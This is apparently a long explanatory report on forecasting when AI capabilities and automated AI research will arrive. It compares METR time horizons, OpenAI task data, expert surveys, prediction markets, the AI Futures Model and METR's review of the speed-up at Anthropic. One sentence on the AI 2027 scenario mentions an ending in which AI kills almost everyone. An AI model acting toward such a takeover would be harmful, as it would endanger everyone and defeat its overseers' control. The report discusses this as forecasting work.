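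The rising tide is compatible with METR's rapid doubling. If making tasks ten times longer lowers success by 6.5 percentage points, a model that gains ten points in 15 months can do tasks about 35 times longer at its old success rate. That is about five doublings, or one every three months. This calculation makes the strong assumption that the pattern holds for tasks of around 50 hours. Still, a time horizon can grow very fast while daily users see the success rate rise by about eight points a year.

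Matthias Mertens, who led the study, concludes that gradual change leaves "a window to adapt". The length of that window depends on how reliable the AI has to be. FutureTech estimates that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, the success rate on most text-based tasks would reach 88% to 97% by 2030, and a failure rate of 30% in 2025 would fall to 1% between 2036 and 2039. The researchers regard their projections as an upper bound because the projections assume that recent progress continues. They also gave the models all the information each task required, which an office may not be able to do.

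### Whether benchmarks predict real work

METR's tasks are less messy than the work in most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them contrived, drawing on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. A computer has to be able to score every task, which leaves little room for value judgements. None requires working or competing with others, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin also argues that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample of people. He concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace office workers.

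Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on both. However, a computer could score even the messier tasks, so the researchers did not rule out much slower progress on the full range of work that software engineers do.

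Better evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update that estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of a model to 35% for launching it and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

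These figures are far below METR's. A model with a 40-hour horizon should almost always complete a three-hour task, and on METR's curve it would do so about 90% of the time. OpenAI's agents managed less than half. (The company's figures cover all its agents' work, not only GPT-6 Astra's.)

OpenAI's two pairs of success rates also allow a rough estimate of the trend. Two success rates are enough to fix METR's kind of curve, just as two Census readings fixed an adoption curve with a known ceiling. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two groups gives:

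| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | Over a year and a half |

The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. The agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail, but not much better at completing short ones reliably. The 80% row is less certain because it relies on extending the line to tasks far shorter than those in either group.

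The technology writer Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion from OpenAI's more detailed figures. He estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for vague or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. The horizons others infer from benchmarks are 33 times longer than his OpenAI estimate and 41 times longer than his Google estimate. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extending METR's chart would predict, so he thinks the gap is widening.

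Familiarity with the work could explain much of the gap. METR's contractors were new to each task, whereas OpenAI's estimates are for a company whose researchers know their own code. When Kwa and colleagues tested a few repairs to METR's own software, contractors took five to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. Dividing an eight-hour benchmark horizon by those factors gives 27 to 96 minutes of an insider's time. That is still two to six times Naam's 16 minutes, but much less than 33 times. Naam accepts that familiarity could account for a factor of ten.

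Familiarity could explain a constant gap but not a widening one, which might instead come from a change in the work. According to iXBT, OpenAI cautioned that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. If researchers give a better agent harder or vaguer work, its success rate will rise more slowly than its ability. Short tasks may also fail for reasons that have little to do with length, such as missing context, and a more capable model may not fix those. Seven months of data from one company are not enough to tell which effect is larger.

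The date depends heavily on this choice. If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work doubles every five months, it would reach a working month in spring 2029, two years later than on METR's tasks. At the pace of the 80% row, it would take about 15 years. If that row mostly reflects a change in the tasks, the true date is much earlier.

Planners can narrow the range by choosing the capability measure closest to the crisis they have in mind. A criminal who breaks into computers can see at once whether an attempt worked and, like the fraudster who copies voices, can tolerate many failures. METR's tasks, some of which involve cybersecurity, are probably the better guide to that threat, and the 50% horizon may even be too strict. If the threshold is a working month, the fast trend would leave five months from November 2026, far too little for a precaution that takes 24 months. A firm that wants to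 do without junior staff has to hand over untidy work and trust the results, so the 80% horizon on real tasks is more relevant. There may be several years to prepare for that change, but nobody has measured such work for long enough to give a date.

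## Expert surveys, forecasting panels and prediction platforms

When no measured trend covers a transition, planners can ask people to estimate its date. AI researchers know things that test scores don't show, such as how often a system fails on their own projects. But individual researchers' estimates differ by decades, and rewording the question can shift the whole group's estimate by just as much.

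### Three ways to collect forecasts

The simplest design is to survey a large group once. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran such surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the latest, it wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 2,052 replied and AI Impacts used 1,580 of the replies. Its main question is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help, which it calls *high-level machine intelligence*.

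A panel surveys the same people repeatedly. Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions AI scientists, people in the industry, economists and policy researchers. It also includes members of the public and about 60 *superforecasters*, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

Surveying the same people again shows whether they have changed their minds, which a new sample can hide. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which new respondents gave almost the same date for human-level AI as the 2016 respondents had. But among people surveyed in both years, the combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076.

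Anyone can make predictions on the forecasting platform Metaculus. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the platform scores participants for accuracy and combines their predictions, which they can update as news arrives, into one forecast. For its question about "weakly general AI", participants predict when a single system will pass several tests, including a conversation test, part of an American college entrance exam and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A harder question, about "general AI", requires a system that can pass as human through two hours of hostile questioning and assemble a model car from instructions.

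### The latest dates

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence has moved earlier in every AI Impacts survey. The table shows when the combined forecast reaches 50% probability for that question and for a similar one about occupations. The older occupation dates come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put the occupation milestone 122 years away, and from Grace's *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

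| Survey | Researchers | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Some accounts give 2060 for the 2022 survey's task date. The biggest change in the task date came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. AI Impacts also invited authors from six venues in 2023, up from two, so the new sample may explain part of the change.

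A fully representative survey would probably have given a date earlier than 2042. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that in 2023, people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and tended to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner. However, Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. The answers were also old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026, since it had collected them in December 2024.

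LEAP's newest AGI forecasts date from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a system must be on the market and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks and at no more than five times the cost. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

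The experts gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, both on the assumption that it arrives before 2100. News reports can easily leave out this condition. Multiplying by the roughly 80% chance that AGI does arrive before 2100 gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, passing 50% around 2057. These overall figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

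AI Impacts' respondents gave an earlier date than LEAP's panelists, even though their milestone is harder to reach because "every task" includes physical work. LEAP's question requires a majority of panelists to agree that AGI exists, which could add some years to the forecast. For example, a panelist who expects AGI in 2040, followed by ten years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2050.

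The Metaculus dates are much earlier and have moved in both directions. The first row comes from the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and the others come from the platform's list of questions.

| Forecast as of | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

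In the sixteen months to June 2026, both dates moved later, even though measured capabilities were growing quickly. Over the next four months, the date for general AI moved more than two years earlier. In late October, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that a weakly general system had appeared by 23 September, a date already past. They may have thought that an existing system would turn out to qualify, or some may not have updated their forecasts.

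A small survey from October 2026 suggests that experts disagree about whether AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, of whom 22% said AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. The survey defined AGI more loosely than LEAP did, requiring only the ability of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. About half of the researchers thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

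All these forecasts predate METR's 5 November report on faster progress at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), some AI safety researchers became much more alarmed about the next year or two after the report. A sceptic replied that the report was missing too much because Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence.

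### How wording changes the answer

In the 2024 survey, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation was 56 years later than the date for their being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It should be no later, because occupations are made up of tasks. AI Impacts assigns versions of its questions at random, so differences between respondents are unlikely to explain the gap. Its researchers don't know why it is so large. Perhaps respondents think of a self-contained exercise when they read "task", and of everything a surgeon does in a week when they read "occupation".

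The form of the question matters too. AI Impacts asks half its respondents for the year by which an event will have a given chance, and the other half for the chance that it will happen by a given year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, sets out the raw answers from the 2023 survey. These are the medians:

| | Years until the chance is 50% | Chance within 20 years |
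|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 20 | 30% |
| Machines can do every occupation | 70 | 2% |

For tasks, respondents asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50% chose one 20 years away. Those asked to estimate the chance after a given number of years put it at 30% after 20 years and 50% after 40. A planner looking for the chance of full automation within 20 years could take 50%, 30% or 2% from the same survey.

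Researchers then have to combine the answers. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the chances for each year, which produced the 2047 date for tasks. Adamczewski instead took the median chance and pooled the questions about tasks and occupations, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. He is not very confident that the median is the better method, but he argues strongly against reporting a single year. He suggests reporting that the median expert gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

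LEAP has had similar trouble. One early question offered three scenarios for AI in 2030. Critics objected that even the slowest described a very large advance, which left no good option for panelists who expected little progress. LEAP had asked panelists what share of their colleagues would pick each scenario in 2030, but it reported the answers as the chance of each scenario happening. The Institute later corrected the wording.

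### How the forecasts have turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of its 172 questions. Four were about AI's performance on tests, and the participants gave low odds to what actually happened on all of them:

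| Outcome | Chance given by specialists | Chance given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so the participants made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 500 by the specialists' odds and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'.

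LEAP's panelists had seen several more years of progress but still made the same kind of mistake. They forecast a top score of 14% on a hard coding benchmark, and a model scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

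In spring 2026, the panel also forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's tasks by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

The panelists' median forecast was a rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Extending METR's original trend from 2025 gives the same result, but METR had reported faster growth in January 2026. The panelists may have expected the faster growth to fade.

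The forecasters may have been off by more on a related question. The median expert gave an even chance of an eight-hour 80% horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. GPT-6 Astra may have reached that horizon in September 2026, since its 50% horizon was 40 hours and a model's 80% horizon is usually a fifth of its 50% horizon. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks.

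Benchmark scores, however, are more likely to beat expectations than most measures of AI's effects, because benchmark designers choose problems that current systems fail and AI companies then work on those problems. In the same tournament, forecasters were too optimistic about technologies that require building equipment. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median specialist expected 600,000, but they captured about 10,000.

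Forecasts about AI can be too early as well. American firms overestimated in 2023 how fast they would take up AI, and the driverless cars that people expected by 2020 were late. Metaculus participants once put weakly general AI in January 2026, and that month passed with the question still open. (A median date should prove too early about half the time, so one miss does not show that the forecast was bad.)

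The most relevant economic forecasts are about 2030, so nobody can score them yet. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a study in which 69 economists gave a 14% chance of very rapid progress by then, with AI able to do years of research in days. Even in that case, they expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall only from about 62% to 59%. An economist could therefore accept a very early date for AGI and still expect most people to be working.

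Forecasters have therefore tended to underestimate how fast test scores would rise and overestimate how fast adoption and construction would proceed, though few forecasts of either kind have been scored. A planner could reasonably assume that a new capability will arrive somewhat earlier than a panel predicts, but should not assume the same about job losses.

### Planning with a divided panel

Choosing which expert to believe would be difficult, because participants in the Persuasion Tournament who did well on short-term questions did not share a particular view of long-term risks. Choosing correctly would also remove only part of the uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

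In the tournament, the median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. If a planner already has a good trend for a threshold, a panel is unlikely to improve on it, at least over a few years, so panels are more useful where there is no trend to extend.

Averaging experts' median dates can hide a sizeable chance that an event will come early. Suppose one expert gives an event a 40% chance by 2030 and has a median of 2032, while another gives it a 2% chance by 2030 and has a median of 2070. The average of their medians is 2051, which matches neither expert's view and makes the event look far from urgent. But a planner who trusts them equally should put the chance by 2030 at 21%. If the planner will tolerate only a 10% chance of being late, the protection has to be ready before 2030.

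The early dates are also less sensitive to wording. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 50% dates for tasks and occupations were 69 years apart, but the 10% dates were 2027 and 2037, only ten years apart. A ten-year gap still matters a great deal to someone deciding when to start a two-year project, but it is much easier to plan around.

Planners can also avoid much of the argument over definitions by asking about specific capabilities instead of AGI. The bank that checks its customers' voices could ask a panel when a free program will be able to defeat its check, and request the date by which the panel sees a 10% chance of this as well as the median date. Its security staff could test new programs every few months, which would show when one had succeeded and how far to trust the panel's next forecast.

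## Models and scenarios of AI automating its own research

AI systems now do part of AI research. If they speed it up, every later capability will arrive sooner, including those in biology and cybersecurity. Forecasters who extend a trend in test scores usually don't account for this, because they assume that researchers will keep improving AI at about the same rate. Most preparation won't speed up with the research, because legislatures will take just as long to pass laws and hospitals just as long to replace their software.

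If the speed-up stays constant, the effect on dates is simple division:

| Speed of AI progress compared with the old pace | Milestone two years away at the old pace | Milestone six years away at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 22 months | 65 months |
| 1.4 times | 17 months | 51 months |
| 1.9 times | 13 months | 38 months |
| 2.9 times | 8 months | 25 months |

All four speeds are estimates of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models by late 2026. A measure that takes 24 months to prepare would be ready just in time for the first milestone at the old pace, but late at any of the faster speeds. It would still be ready for the second milestone, though with only a month to spare in the last row. If AI's help keeps growing, the milestones would arrive even sooner, and estimating their dates requires a model of how AI progress feeds back into AI research.

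### How the AI Futures Model works

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI, using comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and put the median date at about 2050. The AI Futures Project's model also converts computing into dates, but adds the effect of AI on research. It works in a loop:

1. The forecaster enters the leading company's research staff and computing power, with projections for both.
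2. The model multiplies the computing used for training by the efficiency of the software to get *effective compute*. If a company trains with four times the computing and better methods make each unit go three times as far, effective compute rises twelvefold.
3. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more of the coding. Researchers can then test ideas faster, up to the limit of the computing they have for experiments.
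4. AI also gets better at *research taste*, the judgement of which experiments are worth running.
5. More experiments, and better-chosen ones, improve the software faster. This raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

Two things slow the loop down. New ideas get harder to find, and researchers have to train a new model before they can benefit from better software. When the forecasters added the training delay to their forecasting model in August 2026, very fast takeoffs became less likely in its results.

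The first major milestone is the *automated coder*, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as an AI that the leading company would keep using even if it had to give up its human software engineers. The *superhuman AI researcher* comes later, when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

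To predict when the automated coder will arrive, forecasters have to estimate how much effective compute it needs. The model originally based this estimate on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder requires, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August, Lifland and colleagues added two other anchors, revenue and *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

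They prefer coding uplift and explain it with a simpler model, in which uplift minus one grows exponentially. If *U* is today's uplift, *U*\* is the uplift at which the automated coder arrives and *D* is the doubling time, then

time remaining = *D* × log₂((*U*\* − 1)/(*U* − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimated an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The remaining distance is log₂(19), or 4.2 doublings, which takes 21 months and gives May 2028. The date is sensitive to the first two numbers:

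| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | April 2030 |

The two lowest uplifts are the ends of the range METR found in a study of developers. METR thought this range was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The shorter doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose average estimate of their own uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Such surveys tend to give high figures. In an earlier study by METR (2026), people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. When Anthropic published the fourfold figure, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the survey question had been and how long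 people had spent on it.

Revenue has the advantage of reflecting what customers actually pay, but its trend is also hard to determine. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculated that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Much of the acceleration came from Anthropic, whose revenue was growing tenfold a year and becoming a larger share of the total. A further tenfold increase would take one year at Anthropic's rate and two at the 2024 rate.

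In August the three anchors gave similar dates for the automated coder, which Lifland and colleagues took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. A simpler model by Thomas Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, gave a later date. It has only eight parameters, and in February 2026 it predicted 99% automation of AI research around 2032.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company automates coding in March 2027 and has a superhuman AI researcher by late summer. By the end of the year, its AI is far more capable than any person. The story then splits into two endings, one in which AI kills almost everyone and one in which the company slows down and keeps control. Kokotajlo and his co-authors were describing a plausible fast path, and their own median dates were mostly somewhat later.

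Early in 2026 they checked the scenario's predictions for 2025 and judged that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace throughout, automated coding would arrive 35 months after publication instead of 23, in March 2028. By August they put the pace at 70% to 90% of the prediction, which would move the arrival to between May and December 2027.

Kokotajlo's own forecasts moved much further. In the table, "late 2029" counts as November and "mid-2028" as June:

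| Published | Automated coder arrives | Warning from publication | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (the scenario) | March 2027 | 23 months | |
| Turn of 2026 | Late 2029 | 46 months | 32 months later |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | 26 months | 17 months earlier |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | 15 months | 7 months earlier |

The first change is partly an artefact, because one date comes from a scenario and the other is a median, and the definition of the milestone changed slightly. But the forecasters also chose a later date because they had come to expect less help from AI in the years before it could automate coding completely.

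They reversed that judgement in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been around 2030, according to a statement quoted by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. If we take mid-2027 as the new date, the update moved Kokotajlo's forecast about 18 months earlier and Lifland's three years earlier, leaving less than eight months between the update and the expected arrival.

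Revisions of this size can ruin a schedule. A government that trusted the late-2029 date could have planned to start a 24-month project in November 2027. Under the newest forecast, the superhuman AI researcher, the later of the two milestones, would probably already exist by then.

The early tail was a better guide. These are the August forecasts for the automated coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
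|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians span more than two years and the late dates span four decades, but the early dates are only five months apart. A planner who wanted to be at least 90% sure of being ready would have aimed for the first half of 2027 whichever forecaster she followed, and the November update would have changed little for her.

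### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The main reason for the November update was an investigation by METR, which worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, as well as computing and staffing records, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

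The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

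METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, while other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Staff mostly used the models as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

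Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that investigators had found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers with full access might have reached different conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is some confirmation, because he has seen the data, but his company was about to sell shares to the public.

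The secrecy also leaves less time to prepare. Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October, and public test scores could not have shown their effect. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold by 15 July, 16 weeks before the review came out on 5 November. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

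### A speed-up the model had almost ruled out

If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive of the three.

Making a whole company's progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making its staff 1.7 times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt has proposed that software progress is proportional to

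(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With research compute unchanged, labour would have to become 2.6 times as productive (1.7^(1/0.55)) to make software progress 1.7 times as fast. But software is only part of AI progress. If half of earlier progress came from larger training runs, and AI did not speed those up, software would have to improve 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Labour would then have to be about five times as productive.

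Some independent evidence supports a large gain in productivity. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies a researcher uplift of more than two, if each line is as good as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. An uplift of just over two would also be too small to produce the 1.7.

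A planner should trust a model less after an event that had a 4% chance under the model, though one such event doesn't prove the model wrong. Suppose she was 80% sure of the August model and gave the other 20% to a rival in which a speed-up this large had a 40% chance. Once the speed-up is established, her trust in the August model should fall to 0.032/(0.032 + 0.08), or 29%.

However, the speed-up is not that well established. At the low end of METR's range, total progress is 1.3 times as fast, and AI accounts for a speed-up of 1.24 times. That would fit the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that Greenblatt had expected for 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. So the August model may have been badly wrong, or METR's central estimate may be too high.

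Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimate as their starting point and tried several ways of forecasting from it and other recent data:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
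| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the August model's runs that show a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last method is the most doubtful because it discards almost every simulated future and keeps a few in which the parameters happened to take extreme values. If the model failed because it left something out, those runs match the present for the wrong reason and may predict 2027 poorly. When the forecasters also required the runs to have a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. They considered several explanations for the model's failure but reached no strong conclusions.

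Agreement among the other methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use Anthropic's data. The three anchors also agreed in August, but the forecasters still moved their dates for the later milestone by more than a year in November. Mowshowitz thinks they moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### Whether AI caused the speed-up

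Anthropic was also spending much more money. Naam describes an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think much of the acceleration probably came from faster spending of money and other resources. They do not determine how much AI contributed.

METR's finding about training compute does not resolve this objection, because a company also needs compute to test ideas before it trains its main model. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company has a strong incentive to buy more research compute when its researchers become more productive. Once he accounts for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

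Under Greenblatt's formula, if AI doubles the work researchers get done and the company doubles their computing, software progress becomes 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2 times as fast. The extra work alone would make it 1.46 times as fast, so AI accounts for 46% of the gain. The extra computing alone would make it 1.37 times as fast.

Tadepalli says, though, that the company bought the extra computing because AI had made its researchers more productive. Better AI also brings in the revenue that pays for the computing, so some of the spending is itself an indirect effect of AI. The distinction between AI's contribution and spending still matters for forecasting dates, because AI's contribution could keep compounding inside a company, whereas chips and power stations take time and money to build.

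Another explanation is catch-up growth. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's visible acceleration came from starting behind its rivals, since a company that is behind can adopt methods others have already shown to work. This view fits both the lower estimate of 1.4 when other companies' models are included and the fairly steady rise in the best score on Epoch's index since late 2024. METR itself cautioned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up.

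Catching up to the frontier does not easily explain the results of Anthropic's unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz, the released models alone could fit a single jump in early 2026 followed by progress at the old rate. Adding the internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes that interpretation hard to defend. A company that was catching up should also slow down when it reaches the frontier, and Anthropic's internal scores show no slowdown yet. But the evidence that would best distinguish the two explanations may well have been redacted.

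OpenAI's data on its own research tasks are another reason for doubt, because its agents still failed most of the longer ones. However, an AI assistant can save a researcher a lot of time without finishing a task alone, and METR found that Anthropic mostly used AI this way. OpenAI's figures are therefore stronger evidence against an imminent superhuman AI researcher, which has to work without people, than against the speed-up METR measured.

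### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

AI could double the pace of research without setting off an intelligence explosion. An explosion depends on whether each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than it makes the next one harder to find.

Suppose one doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months, and each doubling makes the next one 1.3 times as hard. If each doubling also makes research 1.5 times as fast, the next takes 12 × 1.3/1.5 = 10.4 months, the one after that takes about 9, and the intervals keep shrinking. If each doubling makes research only 1.2 times as fast, the next takes 13 months and the one after that about 14. AI speeds up research in both cases, but in the second the feedback alone can't keep progress accelerating.

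Tom Cunningham and colleagues argued in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Their view is compatible with METR's figure, since a year of faster progress could occur with or without self-sustaining feedback. It could also occur at a company that gets a one-time gain when its staff learn to use coding agents well, then settles into a faster but steady pace. One of the AI Futures Project's supporting calculations is a toy model by Tom Davidson that gives superintelligence in about a year. The model starts by assuming that the feedback can sustain itself through software alone.

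METR's investigators published their assessment two months later, using data that outsiders did not have in September. They saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, but they were not confident of this, and their understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. METR (2026) had earlier criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI could do all of the research. The AI Futures Project's simplest extrapolation assumes that the recent pace continues, without an explosion, and puts the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher at the end of 2027 or earlier.

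The clearest test would be to repeat METR's measurement and see whether the pace has risen again. A year of data left an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so a few more months would probably not distinguish a rising pace from a steady one. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, AI could reach the milestone before there is enough data to tell.

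## The argument for preparing before the date is certain

If the evidence that would settle a date may not arrive until after the event, governments and companies have to decide what to do without it. Many researchers think they should start preparing now. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. People already know what type of crisis to expect, though not when it will come.
2. Preparation takes longer than the lead time a confident forecast will give.
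3. Starting early costs little compared with the loss it could prevent.
4. Therefore, preparation should begin now, before the date is certain.

### Who makes the argument

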